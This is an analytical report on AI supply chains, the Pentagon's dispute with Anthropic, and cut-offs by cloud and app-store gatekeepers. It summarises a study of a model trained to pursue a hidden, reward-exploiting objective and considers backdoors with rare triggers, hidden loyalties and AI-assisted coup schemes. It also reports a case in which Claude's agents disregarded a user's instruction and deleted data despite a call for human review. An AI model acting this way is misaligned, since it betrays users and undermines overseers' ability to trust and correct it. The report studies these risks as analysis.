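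Michael had also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. But an installed model stays the same until someone replaces it. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a complete successor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the successor with realistic requests, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

A week after his first statement, Michael made another that covered only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's true concern. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Their remaining argument was that Anthropic might deliberately poison a future version.

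In April, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Anthropic answered that it had no access to a deployed model and no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*).

The majority answered in September that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", a phrase Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes from the opinion. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds that Judge Katsas called manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes a passage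 in which he found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might manipulate "Claude's design" to keep it from performing national security functions. The finding therefore concerns how Anthropic makes Claude and will make its successors, and doesn't depend on Anthropic being able to reach an installed copy.

The majority was right about the technology. An isolated installation protects the Pentagon from a sudden shut-off, but if it wants the newest model, it has to accept however that model was trained. Its dependence grows as progress speeds up, because an old copy soon becomes a handicap when leading models improve every few months.

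But this is true of every developer that keeps its training to itself, so it is a poor reason for singling out Anthropic. Judge Lin pointed out that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. There is also a large practical difference between a model that stops working during an operation and one that slowly falls behind its competitors, because the slow decline gives the Pentagon time to find another supplier.

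The evidence about refusals is less clear. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. But it was the commercial model that refused the health agency's requests. Judge Lin's order lists training among the protections on commercial Claude and notes that Claude Gov has some of the same protections, but it doesn't specify which tasks, if any, Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse.

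### What each party can verify

The woman in Utrecht can verify almost nothing, because she sees only the chatbot's answers. The insurer can check its own instructions, tools and logs, but it can't inspect the training, and a 2025 experiment suggests that this limits what it can find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to discover the aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send requests and read the answers, failed. The sample is small, but the insurer, like the fourth team, lacks access to the weights and training data.

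Detailed logs don't necessarily show why a model did something. In November 2026 Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, accused Claude of sabotaging its code (Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts*, 2026). Keeper's machine-learning lead had asked Claude to keep every preference members expressed about looks unless doing so hurt accuracy. According to the logs, Claude agreed, but one of its helper agents classed ethnicity as a protected trait and set it aside, and another did the same with skin tone. A later agent deleted the skin-tone preferences even though a reviewing agent had said a human should decide. Keeper says about 6.5 percent of the members who described the looks they wanted lost all of those preferences.

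Anthropic denies any secret sabotage. The logs are good evidence that Claude disregarded an instruction, but they can't show whether Anthropic trained it to do so. The same rule discarded preferences about freckles, a feature Keeper's system didn't track, so at least part of the damage looks like clumsy programming. Kozloski had also asked a competing model from Google to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, wording that made the answer he got more likely. Users had some reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic had backtracked in June on a policy that critics said "sabotaged" researchers' work (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*).

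The Pentagon can do more than Keeper because it can test each version before installing it and keep the old one if the new one fails. A planted behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger could still pass those tests. The Pentagon said it was auditing its Anthropic software for intrusions, but by August it had not said it had found any.

Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude Gov, but it had no logs of its own and couldn't see whether the military kept to the two limits in the contract. When it had concerns about the use of Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, it raised them with Palantir, a military contractor, according to press reports in the court record.

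## What happened when gatekeepers cut off dependent firms and institutions?

A supplier that can't see or change how a customer uses its product can still cut that customer off. Anthropic did not cut off the Pentagon over the operation in Venezuela, but cloud companies, app stores and model developers have cut off other customers or announced that they would. Nine episodes between 2021 and 2026 have enough public information to compare. The gatekeeper wanted the customer to behave differently in some of them, and was obeying a government or refusing to help a competitor in others.

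### Parler could replace Amazon but not Apple

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had about 15 million accounts and ran on Amazon Web Services. After Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Parler admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. On 9 January Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its account at 11:59 p.m. the next day, and Parler went offline at that time.

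Parler sued Amazon, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. But the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, points out that the next clause let Amazon suspend or end the service immediately if Parler was in breach, and Parler did not deny that it was. Parler also claimed that Amazon had acted to help Twitter, but it had no evidence that the two companies had discussed the matter. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to make Amazon restore the service. Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services* quotes her rejecting any suggestion that the public interest favoured such an order.

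On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a minimal site that relied on a Russian-owned service, as Rosenblatt (2021) reports in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*. Parler returned in mid-February through a small American host, five weeks after going offline.

Apple, which had removed Parler's app the same weekend, won more concessions from the company. It restored the app in May, after Parler tightened its moderation. On iPhones, Parler continued to hide posts that its software classed as hateful, though people could still see them elsewhere. Parler had found another host, but it had no other good way to get its app onto iPhones.

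### Microsoft acts after a newspaper investigation

In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and some of its employees were already protesting against its Israeli contracts. After the report, Microsoft ordered a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review supported parts of the reporting and that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

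Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. Those records could show how much storage the unit used, but Microsoft needed journalists to tell it what the storage was for. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes this blind spot.

The cut-off may also have come too late to matter. According to The Guardian's sources, the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision probably caused the unit expense and trouble, but there is no public sign that the surveillance stopped.

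### Sanctions turn a supplier into an enforcer

Microsoft had less choice in cutting off Nayara Energy than in acting against Unit 8200. Nayara is an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns 49 percent. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within days the refiner's employees lost access to their email, Teams accounts and company data. Nayara says Microsoft gave no warning. ThePrint's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025) reports Nayara's argument that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. But Microsoft does a great deal of business in the EU and would have risked penalties there by ignoring the sanctions.

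Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider. Nayara's employees could email each other again, but Rediff could not recover their old messages or files, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. A replacement cloud service is much less useful when the old supplier still has the customer's records.

Nayara also went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored everything on the morning of 30 July, shortly before the hearing. Nayara said that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that the company withdrew its petition. Either way, the court didn't have to decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut Nayara off.

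The length of the outage is also disputed. ThePrint dates the suspension to Monday 28 July, but sources told Reuters that it began the previous Tuesday. The earlier date is more plausible, because Nayara's case was already before the court that Monday. Nayara cut refinery production during these weeks, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The sanctions caused these problems independently of the email outage.

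The German software company SAP suspended its services to Nayara over the same sanctions. Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP* reports that the Delhi court refused urgent relief and that the case was still pending in March 2026, six months after Nayara sued. SAP's Indian unit stressed that its parent was German. The contrast with Microsoft suggests that a supplier based outside the sanctioning jurisdiction is freer to reverse a suspension, although two cases can't establish that.

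Microsoft's role in cutting off an official of the International Criminal Court is less clear. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, who had obtained an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies may not provide services to a person under such sanctions. AP reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

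Both statements can be true, since one person can lose an account while everyone else in the organisation keeps theirs. They don't establish whether Microsoft or the court's own staff disconnected Khan. If the court did it to protect everyone else's service, Microsoft's ability to cut off that service was enough to make the court act.

Despite the sanctions, the court's judges refused in July to withdraw the warrant. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a package from a German state-owned company. Microsoft lost business because of a dispute between the US government and the court.

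### Two apps that governments wanted gone

Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition app from their Russian stores on 17 September 2021, the first of three days of voting in a parliamentary election. The app, run by allies of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny, showed voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. Russian officials had demanded its removal for weeks and, according to press reports, finally threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia.

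The campaign still had its candidate lists and tried to spread them by other means, but the messaging service Telegram blocked its bot during the vote. With more time, the campaign might have built another channel. But the polls closed on 19 September, so the government needed to interrupt the campaign for only two days.

ICEBlock let people in the United States report sightings of immigration agents to other users nearby. Apple removed it from the App Store on 2 October 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had demanded the removal because the app put agents at risk. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, compared it to apps that warn drivers about speed traps. ICEBlock existed only for the iPhone, so he had no other store to offer it in. People who had already installed it could keep using it.

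Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in December, but not Apple. In the Parler case, Judge Rothstein had noted that First Amendment rights apply only against the government. A company can remove an app for almost any reason its terms allow, but the Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing speech for them. Aaron therefore had to argue that Bondi's demand was coercion rather than persuasion, which is hard to prove when Apple complied the same day and gave its own reasons.

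### Model developers and their competitors

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf, a coding tool built largely on other companies' models, got less than five days' notice, according to its chief executive. AI Central's *Access Revoked* notes that the decision came amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said publicly that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other hosts, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered a discount on a Google model.

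OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July, another start-up bought the company, and Windsurf regained access to Claude. Anthropic may have wanted this outcome, but journalists blamed the collapse mainly on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so the cut-off probably wasn't decisive.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it doesn't sell, including China. The rule took effect at once and applied wherever the customer operated, so it covered a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state, and that they could use distillation to copy its models. No government had ordered the change, although it fitted American policy and Anthropic's support for export controls. An Anthropic executive told the Financial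 Times that it would cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The Chinese developer now called Z.ai immediately offered to move Claude's customers to its own model.

Customers could hardly comply with that rule, short of changing owners. OpenAI's dispute with Cursor was more open to bargaining.

### OpenAI gives Cursor notice, then changes its mind

SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of use. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's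 terms by distilling its models.

Cursor had 76 days to prepare, the longest notice its contract provided for, but OpenAI would give it no new models in the meantime. Withholding new models was arguably harsher than the cutoff itself. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and a coding tool without the newest models can lose customers long before it loses access to older ones.

Cursor was not very dependent on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's models at about 5 percent of user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. AI Central gives Cursor's annualized revenue as roughly $4 billion, so if revenue was proportional to traffic, about $200 million a year depended on OpenAI's models. Users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts or reached the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Engadget's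 *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

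OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections on the use of its models and their outputs. The threat worked if SpaceX gave up something it had wanted to do, but neither company has published the protections, so it's unclear whether it did. They didn't disclose the financial terms either, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

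According to Clubic, TechCrunch guessed that the two sides settled because OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and had little reason to abandon a popular coding tool. TechCrunch also suggested that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Nobody has confirmed these explanations. If they are right, OpenAI was bargaining with a company that could offer it both customers and compute.

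### What the cut-offs achieved

| Gatekeeper and customer | Trigger | Notice | Substitute | Time to recover | State behind the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Violent posts around the Capitol attack | About a day | Small American host | Five weeks | None |
| Apple, Google and the Russian voting app, 2021 | Threats to local employees | None known | Other channels, partly blocked | Not before the polls closed | Russia |
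| Microsoft and the ICC prosecutor, 2025 (disputed) | Sanctions | Unclear | Proton | Unclear | United States |
| Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | Reports of a sale to OpenAI | Under five days | Other hosts and models | About six weeks | None |
| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | Sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Rediff, without old data | Two to eight days | European Union |
| Anthropic and Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | Security and copying | None | Chinese models | No overall record | None directly |
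| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Press investigation | Seven weeks of publicity | Reportedly Amazon | Data reportedly moved in days | None |
| Apple and ICEBlock, 2025 | Justice Department demand | None known | None for new iPhone users | Still absent in December 2025 | United States |
| OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | Purchase by SpaceX | 76 days, then extended | Users' own accounts, other models | Old models never lost, new ones after three months | None |

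None of the nine cut-offs was clearly enough on its own to make a customer change its conduct. Parler came closest, but its most visible change was a condition of returning to Apple's store, and by then Amazon had no leverage left over Parler. SpaceX's promises to OpenAI may be a second example.

Cutting somebody off works well for preventing something at a particular moment, but it is a poor way to change their later behaviour. In six cases the customer moved at least part of its business to another supplier: Parler, Khan, Nayara, Unit 8200, Windsurf and, judging by the offers from Chinese developers, probably the Chinese-owned firms. Cursor never had to move. The makers of the two apps had nowhere comparable to go. In both cases the removal gave the government most of what it wanted, because officials only wanted to keep new users from getting the apps and could do that without changing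 the developers' minds.

The gatekeeper was under pressure in six cases. Governments pressed Apple and Google over the Russian app, Apple over ICEBlock, and Microsoft over Nayara and Khan. Microsoft faced protests and bad publicity over Unit 8200, as Amazon did over Parler. Only Anthropic's two decisions and OpenAI's notice to Cursor seem to have come mainly from the company's own interests. A gatekeeper acting under orders can stop a service, but someone else decides when it does so.

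The damage depended heavily on how much notice the customer got. A customer is without service for roughly the time it needs to find a replacement, minus the notice period. Parler had one day's notice, and its new service was ready 37 days after Amazon's email, so it was offline for about 36 days. If Parler had received 76 days' notice, as Cursor did, it could in principle have moved without interruption. But notice is not enough if other suppliers also refuse, as several of Parler's did.

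Recovery through courts and regulators varied even more than recovery through the market. Nayara got its email back within days of suing, Parler's lawsuit did not restore its hosting, and OpenAI waited almost six months before European regulators got ChatGPT back onto WhatsApp.

These cases provide little evidence of what would happen if Amazon or Google disconnected a leading model developer, which no host is publicly known to have done. Parler and Nayara bought ordinary hosting and office software, which many companies sell and which is far easier to replace than the processors for a training run.

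### Threats that leave no record

A public cut-off usually means that persuasion has failed. If a host privately tells a customer to change something and the customer agrees, nobody outside the two companies may ever hear of it. The nine cases therefore leave out the threats that worked best, as well as those that gatekeepers quietly dropped.

The omission could hide almost any result. Suppose gatekeepers make 100 private threats, ten end in a cut-off, and two customers then give in.

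| | If threats usually work | If threats usually fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who comply in private | 70 | 5 |
| Customers who refuse, after which the gatekeeper gives up | 20 | 85 |
| Customers who refuse and lose service | 10 | 10 |
| Of those ten, customers who then comply | 2 | 2 |
| Success rate in the public record | 20% | 20% |
| Actual success rate | 72% | 7% |

An outsider would see the same ten cut-offs and two surrenders in either column. The customers who let a dispute reach a cut-off are also unusual. They tend to have either a good substitute, as Cursor did, or a purpose that giving in would defeat, as Navalny's campaign did. An ordinary start-up with one cloud provider and three months of cash has neither reason to hold out.

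A little of this private pressure does become public. The Russian threats became known only because the app vanished and people familiar with the companies' decision talked to reporters. Bondi herself publicized her demand to Apple; otherwise, the removal might have looked like routine enforcement of the store's rules. Musk made his admission about xAI under cross-examination. Investigators can also subpoena such evidence, but the public may never see it, as with the details the FTC redacted from its study of the cloud partnerships.

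## What changes when one company holds every layer?

Threatening to cut off service works only between separate companies. When the woman in Utrecht uses her insurer's chatbot, Microsoft, OpenAI, Apple and the insurer can each refuse to serve the next company in the chain. If she asks Gemini on an Android phone instead, Google supplies the operating system, the assistant, the model and the data centre, and it designed many of the processors. Google's cloud division won't disconnect Gemini to force a change in the model's rules, and the chief executive settles any disagreement between the cloud and model divisions.

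### What a merger saves

The usual economic argument for integration is that it avoids stacked margins, a problem the economist Joseph Spengler analysed in 1950. Suppose a chip owner rents processors to a developer, which uses them to sell answers to the public. Neither has other costs, and the public buys 100 − *P* answers at a price of *P*. If the developer pays *w* for the compute behind each answer, it maximises its profit by charging (100 + *w*)/2, and it sells (100 − *w*)/2 answers. The chip owner's income, *w*(100 − *w*)/2, is highest when *w* is 50.

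- Two companies: the public pays 75 and buys 25 answers. The chip owner earns 1,250 and the developer 625, or 1,875 together.
- One company: the public pays 50 and buys 50 answers. The company earns 2,500.

When a chip owner and a model developer merge, the combined company earns more than the two did separately, and its customers pay a third less. A separate developer charges too much because it ignores the sales the chip owner loses when the developer's price is high.

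Anthropic pays margins of this kind to sales partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Google pays no outside cloud company when it sells Gemini through its own cloud. But separate companies can remove some of the extra margin by contract. Anthropic owes Google a minimum sum whether or not it uses the machines, so an extra hour of computing adds nothing to its bill until it reaches that minimum.

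Integration can also speed up design, because engineers can adapt the chip, the model and the product to each other. Cursor expected SpaceX's processors to help it build stronger models that cost less to run, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). But the two companies released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, in July 2026, a month before the purchase closed, so they didn't need a merger to work together.

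The danger is that the merged company denies competitors an input they need, which is known as foreclosure. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes a similar worry at the UK's competition authority, which found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The authority also feared that companies with popular products would steer customers towards particular models, and that partnerships could strengthen already powerful companies even without a merger.

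### Who holds what in late 2026

Epoch AI compares the hyperscalers' clouds and laboratories, and the table combines its findings with the companies' other holdings.

| Company | Chips | Data centres | Models | Route to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs TPUs, which supply most of its compute | One of the three largest clouds | Gemini | Android, Search, Chrome |
| SpaceX | Buys from Nvidia, plans a factory | Large sites, partly rented to competitors | Grok | X, Grok Build (formerly Cursor) |
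| Microsoft | Has its own designs, in small numbers | One of the three largest clouds | A weaker laboratory, plus a licence to OpenAI's models | Windows, Office |
| Amazon | Designs Trainium | One of the three largest clouds | A weaker laboratory, plus non-voting shares in Anthropic | Alexa, its online shop |
| Meta | Has its own designs, in small numbers | Large sites, but no cloud division | Muse | WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook |
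| Huawei | Designs Ascend, which SMIC makes | Its own cloud | Pangu | Phones with its own operating system |

Only Google clearly holds every layer. It has about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that comes from its own chips, so it depends on Nvidia far less than its competitors do.

Microsoft and Amazon have the computing power and the customers but get their best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell through competing clouds. Meta has a stronger laboratory than either, according to Epoch AI, but rents some of its computing power from Google and CoreWeave. Huawei depends less on American suppliers than the others, but its chips come from factories that lack the best lithography machines. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sells most of its AI chips in mainland China, so Huawei would hurt few foreign developers by refusing to supply them.

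### SpaceX rents to companies it competes with

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 and bought Cursor six months later. Cursor gave it what SpaceX called "distribution to expert software engineers", according to the Associated Press's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). SpaceX has kept OpenAI's models in Cursor, although they compete with its own Grok models.

Heffernan reports in *SpaceX* that SpaceX's AI processors could draw 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that by November SpaceX had another 3.6 gigawatts under construction and planned about 13 gigawatts for 2027. They consider the plan possible, but at the time they had identified sites for only a little over 9 gigawatts.

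SpaceX still buys its processors from Nvidia. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic userà il data center Colossus 1 di SpaceXAI* reports that it wants to build a chip factory in Texas called Terafab, with Intel's help, for about $119 billion. Musk has also confirmed talks with TSMC about the project, according to DCD's *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC*. If TSMC takes part, SpaceX would still depend on the company that makes most of its competitors' chips.

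SpaceX rents many of its machines to competitors, which it would not do if it wanted to deprive them of computing power. By Heffernan's figures, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 processors. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 processors, and the start-up Reflection AI pays $150 million a month. Together they pay about $27.8 billion a year. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* recounts that Musk had called Anthropic "evil" a few months before he agreed to the lease.

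SpaceX had a practical reason to rent out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that delays in the network and mismatched chips had made the site hard to connect to SpaceX's other data centres. The machines were therefore worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX for running Grok. SpaceX might choose differently if it needed the capacity for Grok, and in August Musk told his staff that the company "must succeed on the software front".

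### Nvidia wants to buy the shop window

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the website where many developers find and download open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI".

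Jensen Huang has promised that the site will stay open to other companies' chips and clouds and that users won't need Nvidia hardware, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Nvidia could keep that promise and still favour itself, for example by making the one-click option for running a model work best on its own chips. It would also learn early which models were becoming popular, which is useful to a company that invests in developers.

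Hugging Face is a much weaker chokepoint than Nvidia's processors. Developers can copy model files to another website within hours, though they would have to persuade users to get them there. The purchase would matter more if Nvidia used scarce chips to make customers accept its other products. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Nvidia declined to comment, and an investigation is not evidence that it made such offers.

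### Google supplies, owns and competes with Anthropic

Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power, offers Claude to Google's own cloud customers and competes with Anthropic through Gemini. In April 2026, Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, and possibly $30 billion more, in a deal that also included five gigawatts of computing capacity (Axios, *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contracts.

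When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Google bought another $10 billion of them. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this cut the financing Anthropic could still request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing, so threatening to withhold the remaining $10 billion would no longer give Google much leverage.

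Google's shares in Anthropic give it no direct control either. Google owns 13.7 percent of the company but has no votes, while the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and a trust can elect most of the board, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

Would the shares at least stop Google from harming Anthropic? Suppose Google cut off its computing power and Anthropic lost $100 billion in value. If Gemini won a quarter of the lost business, Google's gains and losses might be:

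- Business won by Gemini: +$25 billion
- Loss on Google's shares: −$13.7 billion
- Lost profit on Anthropic's contract: −$22.9 billion

The last figure assumes a 20 percent profit margin on the $114.5 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend. Google would lose $11.6 billion overall. But if it could rent the same machines to another customer at the same price, it would avoid the $22.9 billion loss and gain $11.3 billion overall. In this example, the shares alone would not protect Anthropic while compute is scarce. The example leaves out the lawsuit for breach of contract that Google would also have to expect.

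If Google wanted to favour Gemini over Claude, delaying Anthropic's processors would be safer than openly refusing to supply them, because Anthropic might not be able to tell favouritism from an ordinary shortage. Google divides its computing power among Gemini, its other products and its cloud customers, and it is short enough of processors to rent some from SpaceX. If new TPUs arrived late, Google would have to decide whether to use them first for Gemini or Claude. No public evidence shows that Google has delayed Anthropic's supply to favour Gemini, but Anthropic warns in its filing that cloud companies could favour their own models. As a reseller of Claude, Google can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.

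Anthropic has begun to obtain computing equipment without going through Google's cloud. Broadcom, which designs processors with Google, leases equipment directly to Anthropic under contracts worth $161.2 billion, and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent. In April Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with both companies for several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. If the leased equipment consists largely of TPUs that Anthropic runs itself, Google could not simply switch them off.

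### Who can still refuse Google?

| Outside party | What it could do | When Google would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Stop making TPUs | At the next deliveries |
| Memory makers | Withhold the memory each TPU needs | Once stocks ran out |
| ASML | Stop supplying and servicing TSMC's machines | After months or years |
| Power companies and local officials | Refuse connections or permits | When Google needed new sites |
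| Employees | Refuse work or expose it | Within days, if enough of them acted |
| Shareholders | Sell their shares or vote against management | Slowly, if at all |
| Courts | Ban contracts or order changes | Usually after years |
| The US government | Restrict exports or foreign access | Within hours |

The suppliers could stop Google from growing, but Gemini would keep running on the machines Google already has. The suppliers also have little way of knowing what Google does with its processors. Ordinary shortages are more likely than a boycott. Anthropic says TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. Electricity may also become harder to get, since The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes large gains in the November midterm elections for Democrats sceptical of data centres.

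In 2018, protests by thousands of employees led Google to decide not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. But in 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Outside shareholders have less influence than employees, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet.

The courts can protect competitors, but they are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and did not win remedies until September 2025. A government can act much faster, as it did when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5, but that offers little protection if the government wants Google's help with the misuse.

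### One owner or two allies?

A leading developer whose cloud provider will run anything it asks can train and run the same models as a full-stack company, for as long as the provider stays willing. The two companies may lack Google's phones and search engine, but a coup that relies on hacking or secret weapons design would not need them.

An independent host can prevent misuse only if it detects it. The host can't see what a customer is training, so it would probably miss a hidden loyalty in a model, but it has a better chance of noticing an enormous, unexplained inference job. Separate ownership therefore gives the public some protection against schemes that need such a job, provided the host is willing to lose the customer's business.

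An alliance also has to survive disagreements. Google's lease from SpaceX allows either company to leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period, and Microsoft, once OpenAI's only cloud provider, now shares that business with several competitors. An executive with a five-year plan would have to keep a partner loyal throughout, and a partner who had left might warn the authorities. The head of a full-stack company would face these risks only from the company's own staff. A full-stack company is therefore more dangerous than an alliance if the scheme takes years, but its advantage is much smaller if the scheme takes days.

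Google has more to lose than a developer with one product, because a government could punish it through its advertising, phone or search business. It also employs many people who could object. The number of people who control a company may matter as much as the number of layers it owns. A scheme inside Google would need the support of only Google's leadership. A scheme that needed both Google and Anthropic would also require the support of enough of Anthropic's seven founders, and the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board could still intervene.

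## Do inference compute and automated AI research move the leverage?

A scheme inside Google or Anthropic could involve very few people only if AI agents did most of the work, and those agents would need processors to run on. Two developments could change how much developers and compute owners depend on each other. Models now give better answers when they compute for longer, so compute matters after training too. Models have also begun to do some of the research behind their successors, which could let a developer with a slight lead widen it.

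### The same weights with 1,000 agents or 100,000

Developers used to improve models mainly by training them with more compute. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could also improve by reasoning at length before it answered. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord examines what happens if developers keep using more inference per task, which he calls inference scaling. He cites an estimate that ten times more inference can help as much as three to ten times more training compute, though the gains often level off. The gains are largest for long tasks and tasks with checkable answers, such as programming.

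Suppose two organisations have identical copies of a model's weights. One has enough compute to run 1,000 agents and the other 100,000. Both want to search 100,000 programs for security flaws, and each program takes one agent a day. The larger organisation finishes in one day and the smaller one in 100 days, by which time the programs' makers may have fixed many of the flaws.

Now suppose the remaining flaws are so well hidden that each program takes 100 times as much computing to search. The same hardware supports only 1,000 agents in the larger organisation and ten in the smaller one. The larger organisation needs 100 days to search everything, and the smaller one needs 10,000 days, or about 27 years. But if the smaller one cares about only ten programs, it still finishes in a day.

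Ord therefore expects inference scaling to make stolen and open weights somewhat less important, because anyone who gets them for free still has to pay to run them. (An earlier version of his argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), left out the "somewhat".) He makes an exception for people who need only a few excellent answers, for example about biological weapons, because extra inference could bring more of the available models up to the level they need.

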